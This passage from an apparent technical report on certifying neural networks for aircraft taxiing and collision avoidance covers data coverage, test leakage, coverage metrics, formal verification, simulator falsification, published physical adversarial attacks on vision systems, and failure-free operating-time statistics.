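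For a later version of the sign project's system, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) specifies three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, three distances, three camera heights and three sideways offsets. That makes 1,296 combinations, but the paper's data table covers 552 images, so at least 744 combinations have no image. Some gaps hardly matter, such as snow in San Diego, but an assessor would want a reason for each. The table lists only 48 images with snow, and its four weather categories account for only 480 of the 552 images. Tagging every image makes such shortfalls visible.

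EASA wants data to be representative as well as complete. A complete set covers every condition, while a representative one contains them in the proportions that the aircraft will meet. The two aims can conflict. If 1% of taxiing happens in rain at dusk, such images make up 1% of a representative test set, and a network that fails on all of them can still score 99%. Extra images of rain at dusk would expose the failure, but the overall score would no longer estimate performance in service. Developers therefore need results for each condition as well as an average weighted by how often each condition occurs.

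### Wrong labels, leaked images and the final computer

A labelling error can go undetected in testing if the test labels contain it too. Suppose a satellite receiver on the test aircraft supplies the cross-track distance used to label each image, but its antenna sits 0.3 m to the left of where the engineers think it is. Every training and test label is then wrong by 0.3 m, so the network learns the error and the test results still look excellent. In use, the controller steers the aircraft along a line 0.3 m to one side of the centreline, which uses up a fifth of the 1.5 m limit. Only a separate measurement, such as one made with a tape measure on the runway, would reveal the mistake.

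The sign team did find labelling errors. Their network scored above 99% on the validation images, which developers use to adjust settings during training, but lower on the test images. When they reviewed the failures, they found that the most common causes were too few training images for a particular condition and faulty simulator settings that had slightly misplaced the boxes around signs.

Test scores are also too high if near-copies of the test images leak into the training set. The simulated Caravan's pictures are taken 5 m apart, so neighbouring ones look much alike. If developers shuffle such a recording and train on 55% of it, about 80% of the test images will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The network can then score well by memorising that stretch of runway. Splitting the data by runway or by day prevents this.

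Dmitriev and colleagues randomly divided their simulated images 55/15/30 into training, validation and test sets. Many of the images showed the same sign from slightly different positions, so near-copies could have ended up in both the training and test sets. The team also retrained and retested the network until its test score met the requirement. Each round gave the developers some information about the test set, so the final score of more than 99% probably overstates how well the network performs. An independent checker would ask for test images that the developers had never seen.

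Moving the network to the aircraft can introduce new errors. Developers train it on powerful computers and often simplify it to run on a small processor. If they store each weight in 8 bits, for example, 0.21 may become 0.2109. One such change is harmless, but a network has hundreds or millions of weights, and the differences can add up. The aircraft must also prepare images the same way as in training, because a crop that is one row of pixels too high changes every input. Developers usually check for errors by running the same images through both versions and comparing the outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that changing the processor after approval calls for a new analysis of which evidence is still valid.

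### What code coverage shows, and why a network passes

Testers of conventional software derive tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests have exercised. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) notes that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 also recommends MC/DC.

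A conventional rule might stop the taxiing aircraft if it is more than 1.5 m off the line and moving, or if the pilot presses a button. Its three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | More than 1.5 m off? | Moving? | Button pressed? | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
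| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the distance, tests 1 and 3 only in the motion, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. The outcome changes in each pair. Suppose a programmer has added a fourth condition, so that the stop command works only when the landing lights are off. No requirement mentions the lights, so no test switches them on and off. The coverage report then shows a condition that the tests never varied, and someone must explain the condition or delete it.

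The only kind of decision in the small taxiing network's code is whether a sum is positive. A single image produces 32 such sums, normally some positive and some negative, so one test runs every line, takes the decision both ways and achieves full MC/DC. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that, for networks in general, a single test case can give 100% coverage. The tester learns that the loops run, but not whether the network interprets runway images correctly.

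### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Researchers have tried to measure the network itself instead of its code. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. On the small taxiing network, Usman and colleagues measured 67.65% coverage with a threshold of zero. The network has 34 units, including its two outputs, so 11 of them stayed inactive on all 7,386 test images. The test set may lack the scenes that would activate these units, or the units may do nothing useful and developers could remove them, but the score does not show which.

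The largest experiment gives little support to neuron coverage as a target. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steered cars. They altered images slightly to make the networks fail, and in many suites they also tried to activate more units. Higher coverage was strongly linked to more failures in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and was linked to fewer failures in 33. It also tended to make the images less natural.

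The method may explain part of this result. A program that must both fool a network and activate more units has to balance the two goals, and the average success of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage rose. So the experiment is stronger evidence against generating tests to raise coverage than against measuring the coverage of tests that engineers chose for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless, and they note that code coverage may not track fault detection well in conventional software either.

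Usman and colleagues avoided this compromise by deliberately training a digit-reading network to answer "7" whenever a white square appeared in the corner of the image. They then replaced up to 10% of 1,000 test images with ones that contained the square. The network's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, but neither neuron coverage nor a version of MC/DC adapted to networks gave a useful signal of the fault. Five of the fourteen measures rose, mostly ones that record the range of each unit's outputs. These may be worth keeping as a warning of unusual inputs, although a test on handwritten digits is weak evidence of how well they would work on runways.

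Newer measures also have problems. One from 2023, Neural Coverage, scores how widely the units' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two images give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything that the smaller one did. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop.

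The main purpose of structural coverage in certification is to expose code that cannot be traced to a requirement. A neuron measure that found faults reliably would be useful, but it could not serve this purpose, because no particular unit in a network can be traced to a requirement, whether or not it is active.

### Excluding functions that nobody asked for

Cofer sums up the purpose of DO-178C as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else". Tracing and structural coverage can help show this for conventional code because an unwanted function must be in particular lines. Cofer explains in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that a learned component's unintended behaviour can instead come from its training data, when a new input produces an unfamiliar pattern of activity in the network.

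Developers can trace data, instead of code, to requirements. For the later sign system, Dmitriev and colleagues tagged each image with the requirements it served and built a tool to follow the links both ways. A reviewer can look up the images that cover fog, or the requirements that a particular image serves. An image that serves no requirement is like a line of code that serves none. The analogy is limited, because removing an image has no effect until developers retrain the network, and retraining can disturb other behaviour.

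Testers can also define coverage by what happens outside the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes checking whether tests have covered the relevant objects and interactions, the known hazards, and the limits of the conditions in which the system should work. For TaxiNet, that would mean counting the tests that include shadows across the line, faded paint, or starts close to 1.5 m off centre. Assessors can understand such a list and argue about it, but it contains only the hazards that someone has thought of.

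The FAA has described a narrower idea of unintended behaviour in meetings with industry. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it applies the term to a model's output for inputs outside the operational design domain, and expects the developer's data to cover every valid input inside it. Developers can check their work against this definition, but it classifies some failures oddly. If TaxiNet's domain includes cloudless afternoons, the wandering caused by the shadow counts as intended behaviour with a large error. The distinction matters to an applicant because errors inside the domain call for better data or training, whereas inputs from outside it must be detected.

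None of these methods shows that a network does only what it is required to do. Cofer addresses this by surrounding the network with conventional monitors that stop unsafe outputs from affecting the aircraft. The later sign system also relies on a monitor.

### The assurance levels reached so far

The first sign system reached level D, the lowest level with safety requirements. It only reads signs aloud to pilots, who can still see them. The team trained and tested the network on 500 simulated images and about 50 real frames from cockpit videos, and checked the work against the eleven development and verification objectives that DO-178C sets at this level. They judged that it met eight and left out the other three, which conventional methods can satisfy, such as loading the software onto the aircraft's computer. The team did not have to solve the two hardest problems, structural coverage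 and tracing detailed design to requirements, because level D requires neither.

Both problems arise at level C. Dmitriev and colleagues aimed for that level with a version of their system that could brake the aircraft automatically if the crew passed a holding sign without permission. They ran two networks in parallel, with different designs, programming languages and developers, and trained them on images from two flight simulators. A monitor blocked the output if the networks disagreed about the type of sign or if their bounding boxes overlapped too little. The team argued that each network then needs to meet only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

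Level C added 23 objectives to the analysis. The team met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the model on a desktop computer. They used the two-network design to justify the remaining 5, including traceability and coverage. That argument depends on the networks rarely making the same mistake together. The team measured how closely the two sets of boxes overlapped, not how often the networks shared a mistake, and both sets of training images were simulated. If real signs have a kind of glare that neither simulator reproduces, both networks may miss them.

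The sign systems are research examples, and the team assessed its own compliance. TaxiNet's steering function would also start at level C. But the team would put a sign reader for fully autonomous taxiing at level B or A, because a missed sign could send the aircraft onto an active runway. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), which sets out the underlying method, covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

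Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also aimed for level D in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*. Their example, Air Sight, identifies military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft. Automated checks and human reviewers score each part of the work, and the weighted average of these scores is a mark out of 100. Air Sight received 74.7, which the team calls "moderate assurance" and considers sufficient for level D. Some images lacked records of lighting or weather, which lowered the data score and meant that nobody could check whether the data had the gap that caused problems for TaxiNet. When the team added random noise to the images, the network found 75% of the vehicles.

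A single average score is easy to read, but it lets strong work in one area make up for weak work in another. Air Sight scored 90 for verification and 52.5 for quality assurance, which is "insufficient" on the team's own scale. Even with a zero for quality assurance, its overall score would have been 64.2, still one grade above "insufficient". DO-178C does not allow strong results to offset weak ones in this way, because every applicable objective must be met.

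## Checking the network and the loop it controls

Testing covers only the images that someone runs through the network. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover a whole range of inputs. An engineer states a property, for example that the steering command stays between −1 and 1 for every input in a given range. A program called a verifier then proves the property, returns a counterexample (an input that violates it), or runs out of time.

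Aviation already uses such proofs for conventional software. In 2003 an analysis tool called Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's 132,000-line main flight-control program was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. The analysis did not show that the program steers the aircraft correctly, which engineers established by other means.

The absence of run-time errors is weak evidence that a network behaves correctly, because its behaviour depends on the weights. Conventional programs compute intermediate quantities that have names and meanings, so a reviewer can follow each path through the code. Valentin (2022) points out in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that a network often has millions of intermediate values without such structure, so enumerating the paths is infeasible.

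### A proof by hand

The units in the small taxiing network are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is "on" when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network's output follows a straight line, and a verifier can use ordinary algebra.

Consider an invented network with two ReLUs. Its input *x* is the position of the centreline in the image, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and its output *y* is a steering command:

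*u* = max(0, 2*x* + 1)
*v* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)
*y* = *u* − *v* − 1

The requirement is that *y* stays between −1 and 1. A quick check bounds each unit separately. Over the whole range of *x*, *u* lies between 0 and 3 and *v* between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because they include the case where *u* is at its highest and *v* at its lowest, which no single *x* produces. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases.

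| *u* | *v* | Values of *x* | Command *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to −0.5 | −1 |
| On | Off | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2*x*, which runs from −1 to 1 |
| On | On | 0.5 to 1 | (2*x* + 1) − (2*x* − 1) − 1 = 1 |
| Off | On | None | Impossible |

The requirement holds in every possible case, so it holds for every *x*, including values no tester would try. Suppose that after training, the last line multiplied *v* by 0.5 instead of 1. With both units on, *y* would equal *x* + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at the right edge of the image. The verifier would return *x* = 1 as a counterexample.

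A third unit could split each of the four cases in two, and every further unit can double the number again. The 32 units of the small taxiing network allow about 4.3 billion combinations, and 300 units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, like the last row of the table, and good bounds settle many others without a split. Most modern verifiers therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. This can still be slow. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

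### ACAS Xu, a table replaced by networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of its own aircraft and an intruder to select one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), or a strong left or right turn (3° per second). Its designers calculated the best advisory in advance for a huge number of situations and stored the answers in a lookup table.

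The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. The version that Katz and colleagues studied uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers, and the 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes.

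Engineers had tested earlier versions of the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for networks, which also respond to all the situations between the tested ones. Their verifier, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits the unit into on and off cases only after five repairs. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the tightened bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

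Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Six held on every network they tried, including two under which the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved a seventh property, about a distant, slower intruder, for 41 networks in almost 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on four others. One property, about strong turns at large vertical separation, remained undecided.

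The remaining two properties failed. For one, a network recommended something other than continuing a weak left turn or reporting no conflict. This disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The other property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided this was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. That judgement may be sound, but in a certification project someone would have to justify changing a requirement after the software had failed it.

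None of the ten properties covers whether the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran examined this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They divided possible encounters into small cells and worked backwards from collisions, looking for safe starting positions that could lead to one. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision.

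The result concerns an early research prototype and does not show that the table-based system is unsafe. It also does not contradict the Reluplex proofs, because each proof covers a single advisory in a limited set of situations, whereas a collision results from a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools that attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the fastest often needed less than two seconds. The table shows the best result by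 a single tool on five sets of problems.

| Network | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 problems |
| Taxiing controller with a built-in image generator | 203,000 parameters, 4 inputs | 59 proofs and 1 counterexample in 60 problems |
| Indoor object recognition from a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 problems |
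| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | No proofs and 36 counterexamples in 45 problems |
| VGG-16, a general image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 18 proofs in 18 problems |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Nobody proved any of the traffic-sign problems, which let every pixel change a little, even though their networks are a hundredth the size of VGG-16. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's units fixed.

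Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but the network may then perform worse. In one set of problems, classifiers sort small photographs into ten classes. Those trained to withstand a change of 2 parts in 255 in every pixel classify about 84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 57% for those trained to withstand a change of 8 parts in 255. An authority is unlikely to accept a runway network that loses that much accuracy to make a proof possible.

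An assessor also has to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. On a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT's answers may be correct, but the designers of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed.

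Vibecheck, the tool in second place, gave no incorrect answers in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A capable verifier can evidently now be built quickly, but an authority would still need evidence that it is correct. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output its proofs in a form that another program can check. An assessor could then trust the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

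Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers analyse the network in exact arithmetic, whereas an aircraft's processor rounds each result. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer. A property that holds by a wide margin will usually still hold after rounding, so engineers can require a margin when they specify the property.

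### Why a proof about the network is not a proof about the aircraft

Suppose TaxiNet estimates cross-track error, *d*, perfectly but always estimates heading 3° too high. The aircraft settles where the steering command is zero. With a true heading of 0°, the steering formula gives 0.015*d* + 0.008 × 3 = 0, so *d* is −1.6 m. The aircraft then taxis parallel to the centreline but 1.6 m away from it, just outside Boeing's limit of 1.5 m.

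Errors in the two estimates can also add up. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network never misjudges the distance by more than 0.5 m or the heading by more than 2°. If both errors persist in the same direction, the aircraft settles 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57 m off the line. It would then violate its requirement even though the proof about the network is correct. A much larger error in a single picture might do no harm, because the controller can correct it when the next picture arrives a second later.

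In a closed loop, each action changes what the sensors measure next. A small error moves the aircraft to one side, where the camera's view is less familiar to the network and the next error may be larger. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet failed more often when the aircraft started far from the runway centerline or at a steep angle to it. Testing the network on separate images cannot reveal this effect, however many are used.

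Properties of images are also hard to state. Each ACAS Xu input is a distance, an angle or a speed, so an engineer can describe "an intruder directly ahead" as a range for each input. TaxiNet's small network receives 128 brightness values, and no set of ranges for them describes "every picture taken 1 m left of the centreline". Ranges wide enough to include all those pictures would also include many more combinations that look like television static.

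Researchers often avoid this difficulty by starting from one real image and letting each pixel vary slightly. The indoor-camera problems in the 2026 competition represent movements of the camera, but only tiny ones, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, whereas the simulated Caravan moves 5 m between pictures. Even for these tiny camera movements, the problem description lets every pixel vary independently between its extremes, so some of the six counterexamples may be images that no camera position would produce.

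A proof about the aircraft also needs a mathematical description of how it moves. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions behind most such proofs: the system already has the positions of the relevant objects, the designer knows how everyone involved may act, and the equations of motion are accurate enough. Engineers derive the safety rule from these equations, so if the equations are wrong, the rule is wrong too.

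For example, a vehicle's stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At 5 m/s with a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the Caravan stops in 5 m. If a wet surface halves the deceleration, it needs 10 m, and a safety proof based on the dry value may no longer hold. Proofs for conventional controllers have the same weakness because they rely on the same equations. The first assumption is a bigger problem for a learned component, because the network is used to determine where things are.

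### Searching for TaxiNet's failures in a simulator

Running the whole system in a simulator avoids the need to state a property of images. Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's TaxiNet this way using falsification, in which software searches for failures. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not target known gaps in those images.

The team varied the aircraft's starting position (up to 8 m from the centreline), its heading (up to 30° off course), the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the type of cloud and the amount of rain. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then had to stay there. The software also recorded the margin by which each run passed or failed, so the team could plot performance against each condition.

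TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway completely in 9.1%. These percentages do not predict failure rates in service, since a pilot would rarely engage the system 8 m off the line and 30° off course. But a safe response was always possible within ten seconds.

The plots showed three main weaknesses. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It also had the shadow problem on clear afternoons, which reversed the effect of the weather. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under cloud. A tester who varied only the weather, or only the time, could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

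The team then retrained the network with the same number of images as before, choosing them in three ways.

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

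The new images removed the dependence on time and cloud. The last version handled the crossing better but still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team continued training the second network in the table with 20% more images, all from the crossing. This lowered its overall success rate from 82% to 73%.

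Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. Their experiment was effective at finding and explaining faults, but it could not show that none remained, because even thousands of runs sample only a small part of a six-dimensional space.

*SAVER* (2024) used sampling to make a statistical claim about the same task. The simulated Caravan started 5 m off the line at an angle of 10° and taxied for 100 m, with random noise added to every pixel. Estimating probabilities to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence required ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.1²), or 381 runs. The aircraft's probability of getting within 1 m of the centreline fell short of 90%.

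That limit is stricter than Boeing's 1.5 m, and the noise was artificial. Even without noise, Julian and colleagues' aircraft was up to 1.015 m off after the same 20 seconds of taxiing. The *SAVER* result is therefore weak evidence that TaxiNet is unsafe, but it shows how to test a probabilistic requirement without looking inside the network. Confirming a failure rate as low as one in 100,000 hours would take far more runs.

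### Proving the loop with an artificial camera

A closed-loop proof has to cover every picture the camera might take from each position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. The researchers trained this generator on simulator pictures, alongside another network that learned to distinguish generated images from the originals. The generator takes the aircraft's cross-track and heading errors, plus two numbers that represent other variation in the scene, and outputs the image's 128 pixel values.

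Joining the generator to the taxiing network makes one larger network that has four inputs instead of 128. Two of the inputs have a physical meaning, so engineers can state properties in metres and degrees. The proof then proceeds in steps:

1. Divide all the combinations of position and heading into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the range of steering commands that the joined network could give for any position in the cell and any image the generator can make.
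3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach by the next picture.
4. Repeat until no new cells appear, and check whether any reachable cell lies off the runway.

The researchers proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards the centre. The proof covers every starting point in the region and every sequence of images that the generator can produce, so it is much stronger than any number of successful runs.

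*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists several simplifications that the proof required. Colour images of 200 by 360 pixels became grey images of 8 by 16. The first generator was too complicated for the verifier, so the researchers trained a smaller network to imitate it. The proof therefore concerns an imitation of a generator that imitates a flight simulator. If the simulator pictures contained no strong shadows, the generator would be unlikely to produce them, and the proof would not cover the problem that Fremont and colleagues found.

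The grid also adds false uncertainty. If the aircraft could reach one corner of a cell, the method treats the whole cell as reachable, and this overestimate grows with each step. The 2024 work reduces the problem by joining several steps of the loop into one large network and verifying them together. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method's final set of reachable positions was 175% larger than the new one's. A set that is too large can prevent the verifier from proving that a safe system is safe, but it does not make a proof wrong.

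The weak point is still how well the generator represents real images. The 2021 researchers measured how much of the variety in their pictures the generator could reproduce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares a newer image model with pictures held back from training, for the taxiing aircraft and for a car that brakes automatically. An assessor can examine these comparisons, but they are tests on samples, so the mathematical proof about the loop depends on statistical evidence about the images.

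### Altered signs and dirty roads

Outside the simulator, someone may change the scene to mislead the network. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in positions they had calculated from a network's weights. The network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, the network was the researchers' own and did not control the car.

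Two years later, researchers at the security company McAfee used a short piece of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car's cruise control began to accelerate. Mobileye, which made the camera system, replied that a person might misread the sign too. The tape did not fool newer versions of the camera. The test is better evidence of danger than a classifier's score because a commercial system acted on its mistake, but it involved one trick and an old model.

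More recently, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on several commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most succeeded much less often than the original experiments suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they detect it and keep it until the car has passed its location. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames then fails, because a single detection is enough. The same design would also store a false sign after a single error.

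A lane-keeping system has a task much like TaxiNet's. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed a patch that looks like dirt on the road and makes a commercial lane-keeping system steer out of its lane. It succeeded in more than 97% of their tests, most of which used simulation and recorded drives, and took less than a second on average to do so. An ordinary tyre mark that Fremont and colleagues added to TaxiNet's runway had a negligible effect. Tests with ordinary dirt therefore reveal little about what a deliberate attacker could do. That may be acceptable at a civil airport, where few people can reach the runway, but a military assessor has to assume an attacker.

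The traffic-sign results from the 2026 competition are consistent with this, though they concern small digital changes rather than stickers or tape. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 problems and settled none of the other nine. The networks also made errors on unaltered signs. One classified 96.5% of German signs correctly but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs, even after the researchers removed classes that were absent from the German signs. An operator who moves a vehicle to another country is more likely to encounter this drop in accuracy than a sign altered with stickers.

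### From assuring the model to assuring the system

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue from such difficulties that engineers should seek assurance for the whole system instead of trying to establish trust in the learned model. Their main concern is foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers have begun to put into vehicles and robots. These models are too large and open-ended for direct proof, and good benchmark scores do not show that a vehicle containing them behaves safely.

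They propose having the learned part produce an explicit description of the scene, which they call a symbolic world model. It might list the objects around a vehicle, with their positions, their movements and the uncertainty of each estimate. Conventional software then uses this description to plan and act. A written contract specifies the conditions in which the description should be reliable and how large its errors may be. Engineers can verify the conventional software on the assumption that the learned part meets the contract, test whether it does, and add monitors that intervene when it doesn't.

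TaxiNet has a small version of this structure, since its network passes only two numbers to a handwritten controller. A contract might limit the errors in these numbers to 0.5 m and 1.5°. By the same calculation as before, constant errors of that size would leave the aircraft at most 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 m from the centreline, which is within Boeing's limit. Checking this argument doesn't require knowing the network's weights. A network that steered directly from pixels would have no intermediate output to which such a contract could apply.

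The contract gives testers a specific failure to look for, an error above 1.5°, and lets them ignore mistakes that the controller tolerates. It is still hard to show that the network meets the contract in fog, at dusk and with a shadow across the line.

The main objection is that the description of the world may be wrong. Errors caused by noise, hidden objects and unfamiliar conditions pass from the sensors into the symbolic model, where an uncertain guess can be treated as fact. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that engineers should not treat the model as "unquestionable ground truth". They want it to report uncertainty and to answer "unknown" when its assumptions fail. But a network can be wrong with high confidence, as the altered stop sign showed, and such an error would not trigger an "unknown" answer.

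A description can also be accurate but leave out something important. TaxiNet's two numbers could be exactly right, and a proof based on them would still hold even if the aircraft hit a baggage cart on the centreline. Zheng and colleagues propose a research programme and have not yet shown that their approach would satisfy a certification authority.

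## Estimating how much operation would show that failures are rare

If nobody can prove that a network works in fog, dusk and shadows, an applicant could operate the whole aircraft for a long time and count the failures. This requires neither access to the network's weights nor a mathematical description of what a runway looks like. TaxiNet's steering function has a target of at most one excursion in 100,000 flight hours, so the applicant has to work out how many hours without an excursion would support that figure.

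### The failure-free time formula

If failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of completing *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*). A system that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 hours without failing, so a failure-free record of that length is weak evidence that a system fails less often than that.

A convincing test is one that an unacceptable system would probably fail. At a confidence level *C*, a system whose failure rate is right at the limit should have a chance of only 1 − *C* of getting through. Setting e^(−λ*T*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for the time gives:

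*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

At 95% confidence, the required failure-free time is about three divided by the target failure rate, because −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. The table applies this to the civil severity classes.

| Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours | Time for ten aircraft flying 500 hours a year each | Cost at $14,818 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (minor) | 3,000 | 7 months | $44 million |
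| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 60 years | $4.4 billion |
| 1 in 10,000,000 (hazardous) | 30 million | 6,000 years | $445 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 600,000 years | $44 trillion |

The hourly price, from the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Reimbursable Rates*, is what the US Air Force charges other parts of the department for an hour in an F-16C fighter. The 300,000 hours would cost $5.6 billion at the F-35A's rate of $18,600, $16.5 billion at the F-22A's $55,051, and about $250 million at the MQ-9A drone's $830. These charges cover operation and maintenance but not the purchase of the aircraft. They are rough guides at best, since the Navy's rate for the F-16C is only $5,993.

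The table also assumes that no failures occur during the test. With one failure, supporting the same rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 474,000 hours instead of 300,000, and with two failures it takes about 630,000. An authority that accepted 50% confidence would need only 69,000 failure-free hours, but a system with a failure rate right at the limit would then pass half the time.

TaxiNet's developers could save money by testing only the taxiing. If an aircraft taxis for six minutes per flight hour, one excursion per 100,000 flight hours equals one per 10,000 hours of taxiing, and 30,000 failure-free hours of taxiing would be enough. Ten aircraft that each taxied for 2,000 hours a year would finish in 18 months.

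However, those hours would have to include runways, weather and light in the same proportions as normal service. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but TaxiNet's rate rose on clear afternoons. A fleet that taxied only in the morning could complete all 30,000 hours without encountering the shadow problem.

### Why conventional software has the same problem

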